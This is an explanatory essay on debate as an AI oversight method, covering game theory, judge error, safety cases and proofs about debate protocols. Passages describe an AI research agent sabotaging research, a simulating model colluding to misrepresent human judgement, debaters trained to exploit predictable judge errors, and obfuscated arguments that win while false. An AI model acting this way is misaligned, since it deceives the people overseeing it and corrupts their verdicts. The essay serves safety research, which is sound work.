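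The race is a better model of debate. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99. By the same argument, 80 is a winning total, and so are 70, 60 and so on down to 10. Like debate, the race is zero-sum, so players gain nothing by being generous or trusting. Someone who has noticed the pattern can win by always moving to the next multiple of ten, without looking ahead. Bob had a rule like this in the prime-counting debate, where he only had to dispute a half with a false count.

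Players can learn to find such patterns. In a 2010 study of race games, Uri Gneezy, Aldo Rustichini and Alexander Vostroknutov found that people began to reason backwards from the end only after some experience with the game.

### Fairness or failure to look ahead?

*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues, 2002) separates the two explanations more directly, using a bargaining experiment. Two people took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, for up to three rounds. The sum started at $5 and halved each time they failed to agree.

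If the players reach the third round, $1.25 is left, and the first player, who makes the last offer, can keep practically all of it. In the second round, the second player therefore has to offer the first player $1.25 of the $2.50 left, and keeps the other $1.25. In the first round, then, the first player needs to offer only $1.25 and can keep $3.75.

People actually offered $2.11 on average. Fairness could explain this, since an equal split would be $2.50. But when they played against computer programs that they knew would follow backward induction, they still offered $1.84, although there was nobody to be fair to. After the experimenters taught them backward induction, their offers to the programs fell to $1.22. Removing the human opponent lowered the average offer by 27 cents, and teaching backward induction lowered it by another 62 cents.

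The experimenters also recorded which amounts people looked at on the screen, and in what order. Someone who works backwards has to look at the third-round amount before deciding what to offer in the first round. Without instruction, people didn't look at the amounts in the order that backward induction requires, or for long enough. Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation explained most of the departure from equilibrium, and fairness some of it.

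A short lesson helped a lot, which is encouraging for debate, but it covered a game with three rounds and known payoffs. A judge who has learned backward induction still has to work out which replies the debaters could have made, and may not be able to do that on a hard question.

### What people make of silence

Economists study inference from silence in disclosure games. A sender knows something that a receiver wants to know, and can either reveal it or keep quiet. The sender can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender reveals.

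Suppose the sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either show it or keep quiet. The receiver wants to guess the number correctly, while the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible. A receiver who infers nothing from silence guesses the average, 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 therefore show it, a sender with a 3 may as well show it, and senders with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. A receiver of inference depth 1 anticipates this and responds to silence by guessing 1.5. But now a sender with a 2 does better by showing it, so a receiver of depth 2 concludes that a silent sender must have a 1. Economists call this process unraveling. If everybody follows it to the end, the receiver always learns the number.

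With numbers from 1 to 100, unraveling takes six steps. The receiver's guesses then shrink almost exactly as they do in Nagel's game with p at 1/2:

| Steps of reasoning | Choice in the guessing game | Receiver's guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1 |

A receiver who takes two steps guesses 13. Senders who know this keep quiet only if their number is 12 or less. Those numbers average 6.5, so the receiver, though sceptical, still guesses twice as high as they should.

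*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested a simple game between a sender and a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. They were exploiting the receivers' credulity, much as Alice does when she stops before the last pair.

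This result is common. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann report that unraveling is generally incomplete in a growing number of experiments, and that the senders who keep quiet are not only those with the worst information. A level-k model fits this pattern. In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang found experimentally that buyers only partly allowed for sellers' selective reporting.

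These receivers had only one sender to interpret and often only one fact to think about. When senders in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) could reveal two attributes instead of one, they revealed more of their unfavourable information. Debates contain many claims, so experiments with a single fact may overestimate how much debaters would withhold.

Feedback is harder to provide in a debate. An experimenter can tell receivers what number the sender had, but nobody can tell the judge the right answer to the questions for which developers most want debate. Developers could train judges on questions with known answers and hope that the habit carries over, but it might not, because debaters may behave differently when nobody can check them.

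### Can an opponent do the judge's reasoning?

In these games, the receiver has to be sceptical because nobody else will reveal what the sender is hiding, but in a debate the opponent has a strong incentive to reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when such competition can make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication.

We can add a second sender to the game with numbers from 1 to 5, one who also knows the number but wants the guess to be as low as possible. The receiver still infers nothing from silence and guesses 3 if neither sender reveals the number. If the number is 4 or 5, the first sender shows it. If it is 1 or 2, the second sender does. If it is 3, the receiver guesses 3 whether or not anyone shows it. So the receiver is always right at depth 0.

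The receiver doesn't need a sensible starting guess. Suppose they are completely credulous and guess 5 unless somebody shows them otherwise. The second sender will then show the number whenever it is below 5. Whenever the receiver's guess after silence would be wrong, one of the senders wants to correct it.

Competition alone is not enough, however. If both senders want a high guess and the number is 2, both keep quiet and the receiver guesses 3. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally bring out all the relevant information when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition.

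Debate is zero-sum by design, so it meets the condition about opposed interests. The example also relies on both senders knowing the number and being able to prove it in one move. The game with the photograph of a cat or a dog comes close to meeting this requirement, so a judge there can do well by believing every unchallenged claim about a colour.

The eight-number debate doesn't meet the last condition, because Bob can't prove his total with a single statement. The opponent can therefore replace the judge's reasoning when a claim takes one step to refute. When a claim takes many steps to refute, either the debate must be complete or the judge must be able to draw the inference.

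### When rivals can lie, or must pay to speak

Experiments on competition between senders have mixed results. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2021) used verifiable information and found that competition led senders to disclose more and left receivers better off. Penczynski and colleagues also found that competition made sellers disclose more. But sellers competing for a buyer differ somewhat from debaters, because a seller can win by having the better product, while debaters dispute the answer to the same question.

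The experiment in *Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022) came closer to a debate because its two senders had conflicting interests and equally good information. They could misreport that information if they paid a cost. Decision-makers who heard from both senders got no more information than those who heard from one. This suggests that opposed interests may not help much when the decision-maker can't check what the senders report. However, each sender communicated with the decision-maker privately, so the experiment doesn't test the replies that debate depends on, in which one side points out flaws in the other's report.

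Even honest evidence can become scarcer when a rival is present. In Kartik, Lee and Suen's *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), each sender may receive a separate piece of evidence about whether a claim is true, whereas earlier work, including Milgrom and Roberts's, often assumed that all informed senders know the same thing. Senders can hide their evidence but can't falsify it, and revealing it may cost them something. The decision-maker reasons perfectly, so the result doesn't depend on credulity.

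Suppose revealing evidence costs a sender 0.1, on a scale where the decision-maker's belief runs from 0 to 1. The sender wants this belief to be high, and silence would leave it at 0.3. A sender whose evidence supports a belief of 0.4 would gain 0.1 by revealing it, which only matches the cost, so the sender is indifferent. If there is a second sender, the first expects that sender's evidence to move the decision-maker from 0.3 towards 0.4 on average, say to 0.35, because the first sender thinks 0.4 is the right belief. Revealing would then gain the first sender only 0.05, so silence is better. This holds even if the second sender wants the belief to be low, because the expected shift depends on what the evidence is likely to show. Each sender discloses less when the other discloses more, and Kartik and colleagues show that adding an opposed sender can leave the decision-maker worse off.

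If the sender instead bears a cost for hiding evidence, the effect reverses. With a concealment cost of 0.1, the indifferent sender has evidence that supports a belief of 0.2, while silence would leave the decision-maker with a belief of 0.3. That sender expects a rival's evidence to pull the belief down towards 0.2, so silence becomes less attractive. An additional sender then always helps the decision-maker, both by providing evidence and by making the other sender disclose more. If neither disclosing nor hiding evidence has a cost, each sender discloses what they would have disclosed alone.

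Debates have costs of both kinds. A debater limited to a few short statements must leave out one point to make another, which works like a cost of disclosure. A rule that penalises unanswered objections works more like a cost of concealment, and the model gives designers a reason to prefer such a rule. But in the model, each sender speaks only once and can't say anything false. The model also doesn't determine how large the penalty should be when an honest debater may have good reason to leave a minor objection unanswered, as in the 2019 debates.

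## Do a judge's mistakes shrink or grow as debates get longer?

If a judge's mistakes fall at random across the debate tree, extra rounds make the verdict more reliable when the judge's accuracy is above a certain level and less reliable when it is below that level. But debaters who train to win can learn to predict the mistakes, and then where the mistakes lie matters more than how many there are.

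### A toy debate with an unreliable judge

In the eight-number debate, the judge could always add the last pair. Suppose instead that the judge decides each leaf correctly, in favour of the honest debater, with probability q, independently of the other leaves. The debaters take turns, each choosing between two statements per turn, and the dishonest debater speaks last. Both know how the judge would decide every leaf, so they can solve the game by backward induction.

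If nobody makes a statement, the honest debater wins with probability q. Now add one exchange, which is a statement from the honest debater and a reply. Each statement leads to two leaves, and the dishonest debater will choose a leaf that the judge gets wrong if there is one. A statement is therefore safe only if the judge gets both leaves right, which has probability q². The honest debater needs one safe statement out of two. The probability that neither is safe is (1−q²)², so the honest debater wins with probability

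1 − (1 − q²)²

If q is 0.70, each statement is safe with probability 0.49. Both are unsafe with probability 0.51², or 0.26, so the honest debater wins with probability 0.74. A second exchange replaces each leaf with a whole one-exchange debate, so we repeat the calculation with 0.74 in place of 0.70 and get 0.80. If q is 0.55 instead, the honest debater's probability of winning falls to 0.51 with one exchange and 0.46 with two.

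| Accuracy on one leaf | After 1 exchange | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The dividing line is the accuracy, q, that an extra exchange leaves unchanged. Setting q equal to 1 − (1 − q²)² and simplifying gives q² + q = 1, so q is about 0.618. (If the honest debater has the last word, the line falls to about 0.382.) Well above the line, mistakes shrink quickly, and an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.04% after one exchange. Just below it, they grow slowly. A judge who is right 60% of the time on a single leaf is right less than half the time after five exchanges.

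The line also depends on b, the number of statements a debater can choose from each turn. It is the solution of qᵇ + q = 1, which is 0.68 for three statements, 0.835 for ten and 0.967 for a hundred. With ten statements per turn, a judge who is right on 80% of leaves gives the right verdict 68% of the time after one exchange and 19% of the time after two. Debaters who use ordinary language can choose from far more than a hundred statements, which would push the line very close to 1. But many of those statements are paraphrases, which a judge will probably treat alike, so the effective number of options is much smaller.

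### What chess programs have in common with debate

Computer scientists ran into this problem in game-playing programs. A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead, roughly scores each position it reaches, and works backwards from those scores. Around 1980, Dana Nau showed that in some families of game trees, looking further ahead makes a program choose worse moves, an effect that became known as game-tree pathology. Judea Pearl studied game trees whose leaves are randomly assigned wins or losses, and the equation qᵇ + q = 1 appears in his analysis too.

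Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper. This is partly because a deeper search reaches more positions where the game is over or nearly over, which a program can score reliably. Neighbouring chess positions also tend to have similar values, whereas the leaf values in the toy model are unrelated to each other.

Longer debates improve verdicts only if the extra rounds make the final dispute easier to judge. In the eight-number debate, each round halves the dispute until the judge can settle it by adding two numbers. Suppose a judge is right 55% of the time before any debate, 65% of the time on the leaves of a one-exchange debate and 75% of the time on the leaves of a two-exchange debate. With two statements per turn, the verdicts are right 55%, 67% and 88% of the time.

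Similarity between leaves can limit how much the length of a debate changes the judge's accuracy. If the judge is either right on every leaf of a question or wrong on every leaf, length makes no difference. Suppose instead that a misconception makes the judge wrong on every leaf for one question in ten, and that the judge is right on a random 70% of leaves for the other questions. The judge's average accuracy across leaves is then 63%. As debates get longer, the accuracy of the verdicts approaches 90%, because the extra rounds correct the random mistakes but not the ones caused by the misconception.

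### How 0.1% of the leaves can decide a debate

A judge's average accuracy across leaves can be a poor guide to whether their verdict will be right. With two statements to choose from per turn, a debate of ten exchanges has 1,048,576 leaves. The dishonest debater can win with as few as 1,024 misjudged leaves, one for each sequence of statements the honest debater could make. A judge who is right on 99.9% of leaves can therefore give the wrong verdict every time, if the mistakes are in the right places. Likewise, a judge who is wrong on 99.9% of leaves can always give the right verdict if the 1,024 they judge correctly are the ones the honest debater needs.

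Random mistakes would almost never fall into such a pattern, but a simple bias could produce one. For example, a judge might believe whichever debater last quoted a precise statistic. Most of the ways a debate could end may involve no statistic, so the judge would look accurate on a random sample of leaves. But the dishonest debater can finish with a statistic whatever the honest debater has said, so every branch contains a leaf that the judge gets wrong.

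Debaters can't steer the debate towards a lapse of attention they can't predict. If the judge is equally likely to slip on any leaf, and the slip happens only as they read it, the verdict is right with probability q however long the debate is. The recursion applies to mistakes that are scattered over the tree but that the debaters can predict.

Training makes predictable mistakes matter even more. The judge's verdict is the debaters' reward, so a statement that triggers a mistake earns the same reward as a good argument, and debaters learn to repeat it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), describe this effect in AI systems that do research, where optimisation concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect such systems to make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers have little practice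 in spotting. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they check a more capable model's work.

### What the safety case assumes about people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that has made the gaps in this outline part of its research agenda.

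One of the main assumptions, which Buhl and colleagues call "good human input", is that people, or a model that simulates them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. They explain its purpose with an imaginary computation, M, that writes out every possible argument and counter-argument and has a simulated human judge decide every path. M would take far too much computation to run, but debate is supposed to produce the same answer from a single path.

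Debate can therefore reproduce M's mistakes even when the debaters play perfectly. The number in the table is M's accuracy in the toy model, and it may be far from the judge's accuracy on one leaf.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Developers would have to show that the human judgements contain limited systematic error, and that the simulated judge departs from those judgements only to a limited extent. To test the human judgements, developers could run trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where they can check the answers. But good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to fields without such checks, where developers can only see whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. The main danger with the simulation is that the simulating model deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps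 in collusion with the system being trained. Because the simulating model doesn't need superhuman abilities, Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether it is capable of this deception.

They also say it is hard to know how low systematic error must be. The toy model suggests why, since the required accuracy rose from 62% with two statements per turn to 97% with a hundred, and even 99.9% was not enough when the mistakes were badly placed.

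Judging every leaf correctly would not be enough either. A dishonest debater could define a word differently in different branches of an argument. A judge who sees only one leaf would find nothing wrong with it, although the argument as a whole fails. Buhl and colleagues note that some protocols prevent this, but that the one they build on does not.

The safety case also depends on how sensitive M is to small changes. Training gets debaters only close to their best play, so debate yields a slightly altered version of M's answer, and that version must be true as well. In the table, judges with leaf accuracies of 0.60 and 0.65 differ by 5 percentage points before the debate and by 38 after five exchanges. Buhl and colleagues were not yet sure how to show that real questions lack this kind of sensitivity, and left the space for evidence blank.

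The rest of Buhl and colleagues' plan limits the damage from any remaining errors. The agent works in an offline data centre that its developers regularly reset, and the plan assumes that each error will do as much harm as possible. Before anyone uses a research paper from the agent, a checking model debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, three debates would let through one in a thousand false papers, but they would still let through one in ten if the 10% came from a misconception that the judge brings to every debate.

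Buhl and colleagues chose AI research partly because they expected people to have less systematic bias there than on moral or emotional questions. But three of the four also wrote the 2026 paper with Bowkis, which argues that alignment research contains many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate may not work for such tasks, because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

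### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

One response is to require arguments that would still hold if the judge made some mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the judge answers one of these during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any he likes.

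Suppose Alice's claim that a drug is safe rests on the judge's reading of a single clinical trial. Bob can include that question in the set whose answers he may rewrite, change the answer and win. If Alice can support the claim through many separate trials, Bob may not be able to rewrite the answers about all of them. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any ε of the questions. If the judge is in fact wrong on no more than ε of the questions, those mistakes can do her no more harm than Bob's rewriting already has.

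The meaning of that fraction depends on which questions it counts. It could count the questions people normally answer. The judge might be wrong on 1% of those, but if trained debaters steer half of their debates into that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. It could instead count the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can observe these, but still have to assume that the judge is usually right about them. They could also have the protocol report uncertainty whenever the debaters' questions differ too much from familiar ones, which would be safer but would leave many of the hardest questions unanswered.

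Bob's set is also far too large to write down. The researchers proposed freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the question is known but before the debate begins. Whenever a question reaches the judge, the debaters ask Cliff whether it belongs to the set, and they reset him each time so that his answers stay consistent. The developers check that he doesn't reject too many questions by testing him on a random sample. If ε is 1%, he should reject about 10 in 1,000. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. Building him up gradually during the debate might help, but the researchers did not know how, because different branches can put overlapping questions to the judge.

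A commenter raised a further difficulty, using an example in which an infallible source that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the judge. Alice and Bob debate one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite every relevant answer. Alice would then lose even when she is right, unless she has a proof of her own. The commenter assumed that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Measuring ε only against questions on the same subject would let Bob rewrite fewer relevant answers, but developers would then need to know the judge's error rate on that subject.

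The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. The reply was that developers could sometimes get better answers from teams of experts with more time, and compare the judge's answers with those. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stopped being useful for the task, then lower it a little. This second method finds the most error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but it doesn't show that the judge's error stays below that level.

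### Does it help to ask the judge less?

If the judge makes mistakes, relying on them as little as possible might seem safer. The first section described the logarithmic limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues put on the judge's queries (the bits the judge looks at). That limit applies to every question that a debate of polynomial length can settle.

They also prove that the number of queries can't be much smaller. A judge who makes 20 queries, each based on the answers so far, can reach only about a million places. So if every bit of a million-bit input could affect the answer, the judge needs about 20 queries to be able to reach any one of them. Letting the judge choose places at random, and so be wrong up to a third of the time, saves at most three queries. The researchers summarize their result as around 20 queries for a million-bit input, but their upper bound depends on the procedure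 for checking the debate. If a circuit for that procedure needs as many logic gates as the cube of the input's length, the bound is about 63 queries.

These theorems are about how many bits the judge has to read, on the assumption that the judge reads them correctly. If a judge misreads each bit with a probability of 1%, they have a 79% chance of reading all 23 bits correctly in the million-gate example from the first section. Mistakes do more damage when a debater can predict them. In that debate, a dishonest Bob may challenge any of an honest Alice's million correct steps. If the judge has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about each step, and Bob can tell which steps the judge would get wrong, there is only a 37% chance that he finds none to exploit. This hardly matters for circuits, because a judge can check a logic gate almost perfectly, but it could matter a lot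 if the steps were questions like "Is this experiment well designed?" Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate needs when it relies on human judgements of this kind.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) considers such judgements directly. Suppose the debaters agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17. Bob can pick one of her 66 papers at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If she says that 50 do, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob's chance could be as low as one in 50.

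Their protocol therefore allows Bob to object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, and she loses if he can show it. Otherwise he picks a part, Alice divides that part further, and so on until the judge decides a single claim. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false part at each of three levels, he reaches a false claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average. About 190 repetitions would catch a dishonest Alice with 95% probability, whereas checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million. More generally, if the chance at each level is 1/ρ, the number of repetitions needed grows like ρᵈ for d levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

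The rule against sensitive arguments makes sense when human judgement is fuzzy. If 66 papers support the assumption, a reviewer who wrongly rejected 16 of them would still count a majority. But the judge in this protocol sees only the claim Bob picks, and the proof takes the judge's answer as given. If a dishonest Bob can predict which true claims the judge will reject, he can pick one of those.

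### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent sceptic about current plans for making advanced AI safe, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving at a conference in August 2026. Irving had by then left the UK AI Security Institute to become chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) gives an edited record of the debate. Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

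Yudkowsky is pessimistic partly because of judge error, and he has argued elsewhere that people who rate AI systems make regular, predictable errors. If raters consistently labelled one style of handwritten 7 as a 1, a neural network trained on those labels would learn to do the same. The common reply that neural networks cope well with bad labels applies only to scattered mistakes. For example, they can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. Debaters also choose the questions that reach the judge, so a more capable debater can find more of the judge's predictable errors.

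Irving concedes much of this in his published work. In their safety case, he, Buhl and colleagues name good human input as one of the most challenging parts. They hope to improve it with better tools for judges, better selection of judges, and rules that let debaters block types of claim on which people are often wrong. The safety case covers only a system that is not extremely superhuman, in a setting where a few errors can't cause a catastrophe.

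The opponent can also warn the judge about a trick, whereas a person rating a single system's answers gets no such warning. This helps with biases that people can correct once they know about them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges corrected far more of their beliefs than they reversed, though the results for weaker AI judges were mixed. If a bias persists after the warning, the honest debater has to steer the debate away from it, which is possible only if some line of argument keeps the dishonest debater from bringing it back.

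## What if the debaters cannot search the whole argument either?

If neither debater can find the false step in an argument, the honest debater can lose even though both know that the argument is wrong. Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Two later protocols are designed for debaters with limited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate makes one side write out its whole argument, so that the other has enough computing power to check every step. Prover-estimator debate lets the critic estimate how likely each part is to be wrong without having to find the error.

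### A flaw that nobody can find

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof that is thousands of pages long. One debater claims that the proof first goes wrong at a particular lemma. The debaters then narrow the dispute to one inference that the judge can check. If her objection fails, the debater can't move on to another lemma, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. But she may know only that there is a mistake somewhere, for instance because the theorem contradicts a result she is sure of.

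Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in debates between people. An obfuscated argument is a false, many-step argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

Suppose x is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can use the fast Miller–Rabin test to learn that x is not prime. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number, and RSA encryption depends on this for its security. Alice, the dishonest debater, says that x is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. She splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to know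 which. He guesses, Alice splits the half he picked, and they repeat this for about a thousand rounds. Only one number in the original range divides x, so Bob wins only if every guess is right. In the prime-counting debate, he won because he knew the true count for every half.

In a smaller case, Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. After ten halvings the judge checks a single step, which is the false one in only 1 of 1,024 debates, so Alice wins 99.9% of the time with a false argument. The debaters would have to repeat the debate about 3,070 times for a 95% chance of catching the false step at least once, which is more work than checking all 1,024 steps.

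Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for building such arguments. Alice picks a statement that neither debater can settle, such as "the smallest factor of x above 1 ends in 1 or 3". She then makes two claims:

1. The smallest factor of x above 1 ends in 1 or 3.
2. If it does, then x is prime.

Since x isn't prime, exactly one of these claims is false. The second is false if the factor ends in 1 or 3, and otherwise the first is. Bob can't tell which without factoring x. Alice can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, using a new unsettled statement each time. The number of claims doubles at every level, but only one claim at the bottom is false.

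This version would fool nobody, because nothing connects the last digit of a factor with whether x is prime. But in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could build plausible obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. Alice doesn't have to know where the flaw is either, and if she doesn't, questioning her can't reveal it.

### What a perfectly strategic judge would conclude

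Suppose Bob sees he is likely to lose the debate about x and gives up at the start. A judge of unlimited inference depth concludes that x is prime, because if there were a factor in the lower half, Bob would have disputed that half. Alice would have split it, Bob would have disputed the part with the factor, and they would have continued until the judge had one number to divide into x. The same goes for the upper half, and Bob disputed neither.

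Each of these inferences would be sound if Bob could find the factor, but he can't, so the judge is confidently wrong. A judge of depth 0 would have guessed and been right half the time.

A judge who knows that Bob's search is limited can avoid this mistake but learns almost nothing from the debate. Suppose half of the 1,024-step arguments are true and half contain one false step, and Bob challenges a step at random. He finds no flaw in the true arguments, and he misses the flaw in an average of 1,023 out of every 1,024 false ones. After a failed challenge, the judge should raise the probability that the argument is true from 50% to only 50.02%. If Bob could find every flaw, the judge could be certain after a failed challenge that the argument was true.

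A judge who distrusts long arguments will also reject some true ones. An honest Alice could show that x is not prime by writing out the Miller–Rabin test and a proof that the test works. A dishonest Bob could reply that one of her steps must be wrong, though he can't say which. The judge hears the same complaint that an honest Bob would make about an obfuscated argument. If the judge accepts 70% of the long arguments that draw this complaint, they accept about 70% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones.

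Bob could instead argue that Alice's argument has a suspicious form. That might work for x, since he could explain to the judge that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. It is less promising when an expert distrusts an approach to a physics problem because similar approaches have failed before. The expert learned that pattern from many problems, and a debate about one problem gives the judge no way to check it.

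### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed so that the honest debater has enough computation to find a flaw. It starts with instructions for reaching an answer in T steps, some of which call for human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, carries out the instructions himself, compares his record with hers and points to a step he claims is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

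If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it in roughly the time it takes to do the task. If she has followed the instructions correctly, any step he points to will pass the judge's check. The honest debater therefore wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Alice can't use the obfuscated argument about x under these rules because it has around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, too many for her to write down. The honest argument, the Miller–Rabin test plus a proof that it works, is short enough to write down and check.

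Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following bounds, given here without constant factors. S is the amount of memory the task needs, l is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, judge follows the whole debate | T log T | S log T | Constant |
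| Fixed answers, judge reads only the disputed part | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Answers that vary between people | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

For a task of a million steps, T log T is about 20 million. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T, so a rater could settle a dispute about a contract by reading a few sentences, however long the contract is.

The last row is for questions on which people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She says there is a 75% chance that a person would call a particular study flawed, rather than saying that it is flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

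If Bob doesn't dispute the figure, the debaters still need a yes or no to continue. They each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add the two and drop the whole-number part. If Alice supplies 0.7 and Bob 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so they treat the study as flawed. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is, so a dishonest debater can't choose it. This solves the problem with random steps that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018.

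The honest debater then wins with a probability of at least 60%, and repeating the debate raises that probability. But K has to be small. It is small for the average of a yes-or-no survey, which barely moves when a few answers change, but large if the task is to say whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because a single changed answer reverses the result. Even when K is small, the protocol can require an impractical number of human judgements. With K at 1, the published formula gives about 20 million judgements to settle one dispute, if its logarithm is the natural one. People who write proofs like this rarely try to minimise the constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

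After training, developers would no longer ask people to judge. They would trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw, treating his silence as evidence that the answer is right. This is somewhat justified here because Bob can look for every flaw. But it still requires him to predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether approximate predictions would be enough.

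The main restriction is that Alice's argument must be short enough to write out in full, and a person with enough time must be able to check all of it. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part works. The 2018 protocol could in principle handle exponentially longer arguments. An AI system may also reach a correct answer by a computation that can't be turned into a written argument a person could check, however long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether a protocol could handle such computations and still give the honest debater a strategy it can feasibly carry out.

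### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate gives the critic a job like that of a code reviewer who can't find the bug but can say which parts look risky and ask for more tests. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to show that he has misjudged one of them, whereas in the 2018 protocol Bob had to say which of her claims was false.

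A debate with d levels of subclaims works like this:

1. Alice answers yes or no to the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random with that probability. Alice earns an opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. She divides the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for combining their answers.
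4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the claim would be true. It scores this as 1 or 0 and subtracts Bob's earlier probability. Alice earns the difference if she said "too low", and minus the difference if she said "too high".
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
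7. At the bottom level, the judge decides the remaining claim. The protocol scores Alice in the same way, with the judge's answer in place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The rewards grow by a fixed factor, ρ, from one stage to the next, so exposing Bob late in the debate outweighs anything he gained earlier.

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works, and the debaters agree to believe this if at least five of nine clinical trials are sound and favourable, as eight of them are. There is one level of subclaims and ρ is 2, so the opening reward is 0.25, the middle score counts for half and the final score counts in full.

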